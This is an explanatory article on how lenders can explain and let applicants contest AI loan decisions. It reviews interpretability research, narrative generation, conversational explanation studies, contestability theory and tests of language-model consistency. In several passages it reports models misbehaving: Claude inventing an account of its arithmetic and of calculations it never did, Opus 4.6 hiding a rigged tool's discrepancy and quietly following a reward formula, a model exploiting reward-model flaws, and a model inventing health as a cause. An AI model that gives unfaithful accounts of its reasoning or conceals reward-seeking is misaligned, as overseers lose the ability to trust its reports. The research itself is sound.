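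Models also changed the tone or invented a reason when adapting explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to students labelled as boys, even when the rest of the file belonged to a girl. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 44% of narratives for students labelled as being in poor health, compared with 2% for those labelled as being in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the decision model hadn't used it.

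Leaving out the protected attributes removed most of these differences in coverage and tone. It didn't remove errors that came from other facts in the file, and in one case it made them worse. GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of the details in women's employment files correctly when given their sex and other protected attributes, but only 84.2% without them. The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no differences in faithfulness between groups. But Claude accounted for half of the differences in which features the narratives mentioned, and a lender that checked only for false statements would have missed those differences.

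## Explaining one decision at several levels of detail

Instead of writing a separate explanation for each reader, a lender could write one explanation in layers and let readers stop at the level they need. Suppose the lender uses a conventional scoring model and has rerun it on altered copies of the refused application:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Sentence for the applicant | "Your credit score of 580 counted most against you, and your income and debt also counted against you." |
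| List of factors for the loan officer reviewing the refusal | Credit score, income and debt lowered the result, in that order. Employment raised it. With everything else unchanged, an income of $40,000 would have led to approval. Clearing the debt would not. |
| Technical record for the auditor | The application as the model received it, the model's version, and SHAP values of −0.35, −0.25, −0.15 and +0.10. Reruns: income $39,000, refused; income $40,000, approved; debt $0, refused. |

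These texts form a single explanation only if a careful reader could work out every claim in one layer from the layer below it alone. The rerun with no debt shows that clearing the debt would not have led to approval. The SHAP value of −0.15 alone would not show this, because an attribution doesn't determine what the model does at other input values.

This condition rules out some summaries that look fair. The list supports "Your credit score counted most against you" but not "We refused you because of your credit score", because it shows that a higher income would have been enough for approval with the same credit score.

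When the condition holds at every step, an auditor can trace the applicant's sentence back to particular numbers in the record. Approximate agreement is less useful because errors accumulate. If two successive rewritings each get 95% of claims right, and their errors are independent, only about 90% of claims are still right after both. The condition also allows harmful omissions. "Your debt counted against you" follows from the list but leaves out two larger reasons, so the lender has to check for omissions separately. And if the record is wrong, the layers above can match it and still be wrong.

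### Tracing a computation inside a model

A lender with a conventional scoring model can store the program and rerun it. If a language model made the decision, the lender can store the prompt, the model's version and the chain of thought. But the chain of thought is itself an explanation that needs support, so it can't be the lowest layer. Some researchers have looked for that support inside the model.

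*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many of them each respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas.

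For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the model's next word. They then remove the weak connections and group related features by hand. This leaves an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps from the prompt to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut that skipped Texas. The researchers suppressed the Texas features inside Haiku and activated those for California. Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the state as an intermediate step.

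The same method showed how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. Another set deals only with the last digits and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the sum again in this conversation, they found the same features and no carrying.

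Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason. Haiku may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

In a layered explanation, "I carried the 1" would be a clear and convincing top layer, but it doesn't follow from the layer below, as "I estimated about 92 and worked out that the answer ends in 5" would. Rerunning the model on other sums might not reveal the difference, since both methods give the right answer when they work. Circuit tracing can therefore catch some false explanations that tests of the model's answers would miss.

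A model's internal features can support its explanation or cast doubt on it. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step described in its chain of thought, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

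### How much circuit tracing covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs show only a small fraction of what the model did, so the estimate doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. The published examples are also a biased sample, as the researchers acknowledge, because they chose cases where the method had found something interesting.

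The method does not explain attention, the mechanism in language models that controls how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. The replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns. If a loan model gave great weight to a missed payment and none to a later note correcting it, the graph might show how the model used the missed payment but not why it gave the note no weight.

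Another obstacle is the time the analysis takes. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan application with bank statements and a covering letter could run to thousands. The example closest to a loan decision was a medical case, which Anthropic describes as simple, with textbook symptoms, in which Haiku had to suggest a follow-up question about a patient. These figures date from March 2025, and automation may since have reduced the work, but someone would still have to show that the method works on long files.

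### Turning internal states into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that produces readable text directly. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word, and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as

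fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the recovered one, h̄ is the mean of all activations, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect recovery. The copies first learn from summaries of text written by another Claude model, which gets them to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised the scores for three Claude models to between 0.6 and 0.8.

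The verbalizer's descriptions can reveal things that a model leaves out of its reply. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool on a problem whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A lender might similarly discover that a model had decided to refuse an applicant before it read their payslips.

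But the descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training didn't reduce that rate. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source the text didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they check by other means.

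Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check than claims about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls some descriptions "implausible" rather than false. A description of a baking recipe as being about dogs, for example, is unlikely to be a true account of the model's computation, but nobody can rule it out.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

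In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the training score measures the wrong thing, because the reconstructor can find the right activation from a description even if the description is wrong about what that activation does.

For a loan decision, the verbalizer might write, "This state concerns the applicant's debt of $10,000, and the model is treating the debt as grounds for refusal." The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the mention of the debt alone. An auditor cares about the claim that the model is treating the debt as grounds for refusal, but that claim affects the score only as far as its wording changes the recovered numbers. A false claim in similar words could score just as well.

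Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth affects the score. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, recovery worsened more if the claims were true than if they were false. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. They also point out that removing false claims on a related topic worsened recovery more than removing unrelated ones, which is expected if the score depends on closeness to the topic instead of truth.

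Another experiment comes closer to testing an explanation. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions and used the reconstructor to convert this edit into a change in Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the state described by the verbalizer affected the choice. According to Šekrst and Geld, it doesn't show whether that state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or simply a tendency towards even numbers.

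Šekrst and Geld recommend routine tests of this kind. They also propose splitting a description into two fields, one that identifies a state and one that explains it, and marking untested explanations as hypotheses. They worry most about cases where no independent check exists, such as whether a model secretly believes it is being tested.

Loan decisions are easier in this respect. If a description suggests that an applicant's church membership counted against them, the lender can delete the reference to the church and rerun the file several times. The results of those runs belong in the technical record, since the description is only a guide to what to test.

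Natural language autoencoders also cover only part of a decision. A score of 0.7 means that the text preserves 70% of the variation in activations at one layer, not 70% of the reasons for a refusal. The results can also depend heavily on which layer is chosen. In an audit of a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models, an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle of the network produced descriptions that explicitly mentioned reward-model flaws. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, mentioned some of the resulting habits but never the general idea. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A lender would have to choose which parts of a long file to examine and could miss the part that affected the decision.

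For now, the most dependable record of a language model's decision consists of the exact file, the model version and the results of repeated runs on altered files. Such a record can show that the model would have approved the file with an income of $40,000 but, as the addition example illustrates, not how the model reached its answer.

### From numbers to prose

The next step is to turn the record into sentences. Even when given the correct numbers, language models often make mistakes here, such as presenting a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) sorts these mistakes into wrong rank, wrong direction and wrong value. In one of its examples, a narrative about a student gives the wrong value for going out (5 times instead of 4), reverses the direction of weekend drinking's effect, and swaps the ranks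 of going out and past failures.

In their system, one language model writes a narrative of at most ten sentences about the four most important features. Another extracts the rank, direction and value that the narrative gives for each feature. An ordinary program compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches, and the first model revises the narrative. He and Martens tested several versions of the system with five language models and five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the basic version performed best, reducing the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% in three rounds.

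Checking the claims with a program is safer than asking a language model whether a narrative seems faithful, because the program applies the same rule every time. But the claims still have to be extracted correctly, and the program can't check anything that wasn't extracted. For example, in the sentence "Your income of $25,000 counted against you because it would not have covered the repayments," the value and direction are right, and the rank may be too. But nothing in the SHAP table supports the part after "because", which is the part an applicant would probably remember.

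Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about this kind of distortion, citing *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) for the observation that narratives can over-interpret an explanation method's output, omit parts of it or invent causal claims. *MAINLE* itself presents a layered system that approximates a classifier with a simpler, interpretable model, then uses four language-model agents (explainer, translator, simplifier and parser) to turn the result into a conversation. Non-experts found the system's simplified explanations easier to understand than those from a single explainer on every criterion that Serafim and colleagues measured.

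That is an advantage, but each step in such a system can change the meaning. The simpler model may differ from the classifier, the first text may differ from the simpler model, and the simplified text may differ from the first. He and Martens note that *MAINLE* has no agent to find and correct mistakes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend tightly worded prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step. For the loan, a program could fill in a form with each factor's name, value, direction and rank, and the result of any rerun. The language model would then turn the form into sentences, with instructions to add nothing. Because the form has no space for a cause, the verification step could flag any sentence containing "because" unless a rerun supported it. The explanation would be stiffer than free prose, but a person could trace every sentence to a line in the form.

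### Moving between layers by asking questions

A reader who wants more detail could ask for it. TalkToModel, an early system by Slack and colleagues, let people ask about a machine-learning model's predictions in ordinary language. Most participants in its user study preferred it and did better with it, according to *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), which reports a larger test of how such conversations affect people's judgment.

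In one study, 306 people acted as loan officers. Each person judged ten applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the recommendation. The other four groups could also explore it with five explanation methods, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different inputs.

These four groups had access to the same methods through different interfaces. One used a dashboard with tabs. Another used a simple chatbot that offered questions as buttons, and a third used a version of this chatbot that drew attention to the features the person had relied on when deciding alone. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which chose a suitable method and explained the method's output.

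| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Button chatbot with feedback | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
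| Average time, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The row about keeping a correct answer matters most for judging reliance. People who saw only the recommendation resisted bad advice 57% of the time, and every kind of explanation cut that figure by roughly half or more. With the GPT-4 chatbot it fell to 11%, significantly lower than with the dashboard. The two button chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so conversation itself may not have been the problem.

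Overall accuracy hardly changed, because explanations also led people to accept more good advice. Always following the AI would have scored 70%, higher than the average of any group. A lender that looked only at accuracy could therefore miss that its loan officers had almost stopped correcting the AI's mistakes.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling that they understand how something works better than they really do. They report in their abstract that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard. But in their statistical tests, the button chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard on either, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on the one objective measure of understanding.

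However, someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score on that measure, because it compares the three features that people named as most important to their own decision with the SHAP ranking for the AI. The figures for resisting bad advice are also noisy, since each person saw only three wrong recommendations. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plans, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the gap between 57% and 11% is large, and a more fluent chatbot wouldn't necessarily close it.

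The participants were reviewing decisions, so the results apply more directly to the loan officer than to the applicant. A chatbot creates a new difficulty for both, because the lender can check every claim in a written explanation before sending it, but a chatbot makes new claims with every reply, and each has to follow from the record. The chatbot could show the relevant line of the record beside each answer and reply "The lender hasn't tested that" when no line applies. In Xuan and colleagues' study, a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the current explanation helped people recognize unsupported conclusions.

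### Testing whether the layers agree

A claim checker compares texts, but readers can draw different conclusions from texts that don't contradict each other. A lender could test for this by giving each layer to a different group of readers and asking every group the same questions, such as "Would the model have approved this applicant with no debt?" Readers could also answer "I can't tell."

People who had seen only the applicant's sentence should often choose "I can't tell", which is acceptable because the sentence contains less information. If many of them answered "yes", the sentence would be misleading, because the rerun in the record shows a refusal. The lender should therefore count answers that contradict the record separately from "I can't tell" answers. It could also put the same questions to people who had used the chatbot, to find out whether the conversation made their answers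 match the record more closely or only made them more confident.

This test would show whether readers' beliefs match the record. Someone would also have to test whether the record matches the model, by using the record to predict the model's decisions on new applications that differ in one or two facts and then running those applications through the model.

Researchers have tested separate parts of this chain. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs with a model's behaviour on short prompts, He and Martens compared narratives with SHAP tables, and Musicco and colleagues compared texts for three audiences with a stored prediction. None of these studies followed a language model's decision from its computation to a sentence for the person affected. A lender that uses a language model to decide can support "We would have approved an income of $40,000" by rerunning the model with that income,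 but it has no comparable support for "The model refused you because it judged that you couldn't afford the repayments."

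## What a person needs to contest a decision

A person contesting a decision needs evidence that it was wrong, which even an accurate explanation may not provide. Suppose a lender refuses a loan, reruns its model and truthfully tells the applicant, "With an income of $43,000, you would have got the loan." This helps an applicant who accepts the refusal and hopes to earn more, but not one who wants the lender to reverse it.

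### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes that explanations can serve.

Justification concerns whether a lender should use a model at all. The lender has to provide evidence of the model's overall record, such as its accuracy and its treatment of different groups. A lender may be justified in using a model that is right about 95% of applicants, even if it is wrong about a particular applicant.

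With recourse, such as the sentence about $43,000, the applicant accepts the refusal and tries to get a better result next time. Recourse assumes that the lender and the applicant are cooperating.

To contest a decision, a loan applicant needs information that gives them grounds to demand that the lender revoke it. An applicant who suspects an error has to do most of the searching, since the lender may prefer not to find one.

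Huang and Grote describe two standards for the information a person needs to contest a decision. A triggering standard requires information strong enough to start a review, while an overturn standard requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence that warrants reversal, which is one reason they expect less from counterfactual explanations.

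### What a correct decision would have been

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the lender's own aim, which is to lend only to people who will repay. They then define three decisions about the same applicant:

| Decision | The lender approves if |
|---|---|
| The one that fits the true outcome | y = 1 |
| The one that the applicant's real data warrant | p(x) > τ |
| The one that the lender actually makes | p̂(x̃) > τ |

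Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, x is the applicant's real data, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those data repays. The lender can't be certain of the real data and doesn't know the true probability, so it uses the data it has recorded, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. The threshold τ reflects how much risk the lender accepts.

A lender's decision can differ from the one the applicant's data warrant, which can itself differ from the one that fits the outcome. Suppose the lender approves loans when the chance of repayment is at least 0.70. The model estimates the applicant's chance at 0.66, but the true chance for people with the same data is 0.74. The lender refuses, although the data warrant approval. But if the applicant would have lost their job and defaulted, the refusal fits what would have happened.

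Freiesleben and colleagues take the lender's standards as given, so their account does not cover an applicant's complaint that a threshold of 0.70 is too strict. Accepting those standards makes a successful challenge harder to dismiss, because the applicant shows that the lender failed to follow them.

They rank challenges by strength, with the strongest at the top:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Suitable evidence |
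|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The refusal doesn't fit whether this applicant would repay | Important evidence that the lender left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's real data warrant approval | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere contestability" | The model decides wrongly about this application or a similar one | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
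| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model's estimate is off for this application or a similar one | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Most models make some errors near any given applicant, so the two lower levels are weak reasons to reverse a refusal.

### Why an odd explanation doesn't prove the refusal wrong

Using the old German loan records, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree that refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Almost anyone would find this suspicious. The model was indeed poor, classifying about 68% of test cases correctly when approving everyone would have scored about 70%.

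The counterfactual conflicts with the intuition that nearly identical applications deserve the same decision. If that intuition is correct here, the model made the wrong decision for one of the two amounts, but that might be the amount it approved.

A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows how. Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.50 and the model doubles every low probability. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender refuses. A similar applicant with a true chance of 0.26 gets 0.52, and the lender approves. Both should have been refused, so the counterfactual exposes a real error, but correcting it would not change the first applicant's refusal.

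LIME has a similar weakness. It computes attributions by fitting a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near one case. It counted asking for more money in the German applicant's favour. Such a result can show that the model's estimates are wrong, but they may still fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.60, an estimate of 0.80 is too high but still leads to the correct approval.

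An Anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the same decision for similar cases. In another German example, the Anchor for a refusal combined the state of the applicant's checking account with a loan of more than 31 months. Someone might object that large savings should be enough for approval even on a long loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the Anchor and the objector's rule overlap enough, such a conflict shows that there is a wrong decision among similar cases.

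Their counterexample for Anchors covers only a person to whom the intuitive rule doesn't apply. If savings above some amount are sufficient for approval, and the applicant has more than that amount, the refusal is wrong. The applicant can show this from the rule and the savings, without an Anchor. The hard part is convincing the lender that the rule has no exceptions.

### Three grounds for reversal

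Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. The loan figures that illustrate them here are invented, and the lender's threshold is always 0.70.

Equally good models may disagree about the applicant, which is known as predictive multiplicity. When a lender trains a model, some of its choices are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but decide differently about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and 13 refuse the applicant while 7 approve. Then

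probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse) = 7/20 = 0.35

Of the 20 models, 13 are wrong if the applicant's data warrant approval and 7 are wrong if the data warrant refusal, so at least 35% are wrong about this applicant. The calculation assumes that the recorded data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

However, 35% is not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If the data warrant refusal, the lender's model is one of the 13 that got it right. The split shows that the result depended on arbitrary choices, which is a strong reason for a review but doesn't settle what the review should conclude. The applicant is a borderline case if the models' estimates all lie between 0.66 and 0.73. If the estimates range from 0.40 to 0.90, the models have learned little about similar applicants, and the lender should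 probably ask for more information.

Wrong data are a more decisive ground for contesting a decision. Suppose the file lists a $10,000 debt that the applicant has already repaid. The model estimates a 0.66 chance that the applicant will repay the new loan with the debt on file, and 0.74 without it, which is above the threshold. This proves more than an ordinary counterfactual because the corrected application describes the applicant's actual situation. The argument assumes that the model decides correctly when its data are correct, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly deny that.

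An applicant who owes the money can therefore use the sentence "Without the debt, you would have got the loan" as recourse, while one who doesn't owe it can use it as a ground for reversal. If the correction had raised the estimate only to 0.69, the lender would still have to fix the file, but the refusal would stand. To find out whether a correction would change the decision, the applicant needs to see the recorded data and have the model run on corrected data.

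The lender may also have left out evidence that would outweigh the rest. Suppose the applicant has signed a contract for a permanent job at $45,000 a year, starting next month, but the model uses only last year's income. The estimate of 0.66 may be right for people with the same recorded data as the applicant. But if 80% of those who also have such a contract repay, approval is warranted.

A lender rarely has a figure like that 80%, because it never collected the information. So the applicant has to argue that the contract matters, and the two sides negotiate. Some errors cannot be shown with any evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose finances all point to default but who will later win the lottery and repay.

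They support this ground with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are as good as the data allow. The proof holds for a threshold of 0.50 but not for thresholds in general. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 0.70 chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each have a 0.71 chance. The lender approves them all, and 58 default. New evidence then divides them into 100 with a chance of 0.69 and 100 with a chance of 0.73. The lender now refuses the first group, 69 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 27 of whom default, so it makes 96 wrong decisions instead of 58.

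The extra evidence may still benefit the lender. A threshold of 0.70 makes sense if a default costs 7/3 as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, and with those costs the extra evidence lowers the total slightly. So a lender has good reason to consider all the evidence, but this won't necessarily reduce mistaken refusals.

### The case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions as well as change future ones, according to Huang and Grote. A loan applicant who learns that the decision depended on income can check whether the lender recorded it correctly. This helps when a lender holds thousands of records about someone, since checking them all would take far longer.

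Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination, a kind of complaint that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant but would have approved an otherwise identical applicant of another race. This counterfactual concerns the applicant's own refusal, not an error in a similar case, and race is not a legitimate reason to refuse. Huang and Grote argue that it is enough to demand a review, even if race wasn't the main reason and a smaller change, such as a slightly higher income, would also have led to approval.

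A person contesting a decision often needs more than a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Besides learning that a better test score would have got him an interview, he had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score but didn't affect his work.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran this kind of comparison on language models. They gave four small open models two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The second version kept the applicant's finances the same but moved the home to a mostly white area of the same city with a similar relative income. Three models rejected the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama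 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. The prompt stated the minority share of the area's population, so a lender that left it out might see smaller gaps.

When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the original, even if its decisions hardly changed overall. Telling the models to avoid bias increased the difference in how often they cited "Other". An applicant can dispute a wrong debt but can't dispute "Other", so a specific explanation is valuable even when it can't prove an error.

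### Letting applicants choose the questions

A lender can disclose harmless counterfactuals and withhold incriminating ones. A person may also need many tries to find an incriminating one. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Three suspect yes-or-no facts give 7 combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

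Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The applicant might ask about a different postcode, or about the debt they have repaid. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A case worker who knows the system, the law and previous complaints could help applicants use their queries well.

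The best first query would probably be the applicant's own true details. If the model approves the application, something in the lender's file must differ from those details, and the applicant doesn't need to guess which entry is wrong. This works only if the lender reveals which facts the model uses and the model gives consistent answers.

Even well-chosen queries would miss some errors:

| Possible error | Would the applicant's queries reveal it? | More direct evidence |
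|---|---|---|
| The lender recorded a debt that the applicant has repaid | Yes, if the applicant tests the debt or enters all their true details | A copy of the recorded data |
| The decision depended on race or a stand-in for it, such as a postcode | Yes, if the applicant tests the right fact or combination | Tests on many pairs of applications |
| Equally good models disagree | No, because the queries reach only one model | The split among the models |
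| The model has no place for the new job contract | No | The contract itself |
| The model's general pattern doesn't fit this person | Only in part | Specialist knowledge |

For the last kind of error, Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. A query shows that the prediction depends on his diet, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The query is useful only to someone who knows both medical facts.

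Huang and Grote acknowledge that for plain mistakes in the data, such as an outdated debt-to-income ratio, showing people their records is simpler than giving them any counterfactual. They agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that a single counterfactual chosen by the lender isn't enough. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that European law may already give people rights to better evidence.

### When a language model decides from documents

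Freiesleben and colleagues wrote about models that turn a fixed list of facts into a probability. A language model may instead read an application form, payslips and a covering letter, and write "refused". Their three grounds have natural counterparts in that setting, but these are an extension of their argument and their theorems don't cover them:

| Ground for a scoring model | Counterpart for a language model | Possible test |
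|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | One model gives different decisions when the lender reruns it or rewords the prompt | Repeat the decision many times |
| The recorded data are wrong | The documents are right, but the model misreads them or invents a fact | State the fact plainly and rerun |
| The lender left out important evidence | The evidence is in the file, but the model ignores it | Highlight or delete the passage and rerun |

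There is good evidence that language models make inconsistent decisions. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two models rewrite each of 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles, such as that of an older college graduate, without changing the facts. GPT-5-mini then decided whether each complaint deserved money. Its answer varied across the 36 versions for 22.9% of complaints, and two versions of the same complaint got different answers 6.3% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 14.6% and 3.8%.

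Average differences between groups of writers were at most half a percentage point, so a check for group bias alone would have missed most of this inconsistency. Some rewrites changed a fact, but when Priest excluded those that either of two other models had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency in a sample of complaints was still 94% as high as before. Chance probably explains part of the inconsistency, because GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on about 3% of identical texts when Priest ran them again later, though that 3% includes changes that didn't involve money.

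Models can also change their answers with the temperature at zero, the setting that should minimize randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' replies to 50 prompts, ten times each. All ten runs agreed on 40 prompts, and on the other ten about a third of pairs of runs disagreed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a model's verdicts changed on a rerun, but the two chatbots it compared were chosen to be close in quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that one model changed its verdict only when its average probability was within 0.1 of the threshold. The models in these studies were judging written answers, not loan applications, but an applicant at 0.66 with a threshold of 0.70 is a similarly close case.

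Newer models may be more consistent where a rule settles the answer. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a legal experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reached the same outcomes in every condition and repetition, while GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of cases. Deciding whether someone is likely to repay a loan usually leaves more room for judgment than applying such a rule.

Suppose the lender reruns the refused file 20 times and gets 13 refusals and 7 approvals. The lender can't have a reason to prefer the first run to the others, so the applicant has a strong claim to a review. The split doesn't show that approval is correct, though, and approving anyone who gets one favourable run would be a bad rule, because an applicant with a 35% chance of approval on each run has an 88% chance of at least one approval in five runs.

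The lender could decide by majority vote or send split cases to a loan officer. Voting may not help much when the wording causes the problem. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, a model refused a loan application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same finances in flawless English. Priest also had each complaint rewritten in three standard styles and took the majority decision, but this lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. A lender should both rerun the prompt and reword it, because according to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a model can improve on one test while getting worse on the other.

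Models also often make reading errors. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from résumés and asked four models to check for each one. The models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals. A model that misses a missing qualification might also miss a line in a bank statement showing that a debt has been cleared.

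The misleading fact may not be in the applicant's file, because some systems also show the model past cases as a guide. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of similar cases made four of seven models more likely to reach the same outcome in close calls. When the researchers gave DeepSeek wrong outcomes, its decisions repeated the errors, and instructions didn't remove the influence. An applicant could be refused a loan because of a mistake in a stranger's record, which they wouldn't find by checking their own.

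A fact can also change a model's score without changing its decision. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. For a loan, the lender could delete the passage about the new job and rerun the file. If the decisions don't change, the passage may have had no effect on the model, or too little to change the outcome. Moving the contract to the top of the file, or stating its terms in one plain sentence, would help to distinguish these two cases.

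A language model can read whatever the applicant sends, including a job contract that a scoring model couldn't consider without a field for it. The lender can run the file several times with and without the contract and compare the results. It should use the original model version, because an update can also change the answers. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of rules rose from 89.7% to 98.5% in a month under the same model name.

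Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of reading legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer on all twelve runs for 25 of 30 items, and four of those 25 answers were wrong. If a model misreads an applicant's payslip in the same way on every run, rerunning the file unchanged will only make the refusal look more reliable. To find the error, someone has to compare the payslip with what the model took from it.

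## Explanations that users can correct

A loan applicant who notices that the lender's model misread a payslip will probably tell the chatbot first. The chatbot may ignore the payslip and repeat the refusal, or it may give in to anyone who complains, including people who were correctly refused. A decision isn't properly contestable if the system does either.

### What happens when someone objects

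Many tests of this behaviour count only how often a model changes its answer. *FIGS* (2026) points out that two benchmarks, SycEval and SYCON Bench, give a justified correction and a capitulation the same label. In one set of scenarios, 14 of the 25 position changes that SYCON Bench recorded were correct updates.

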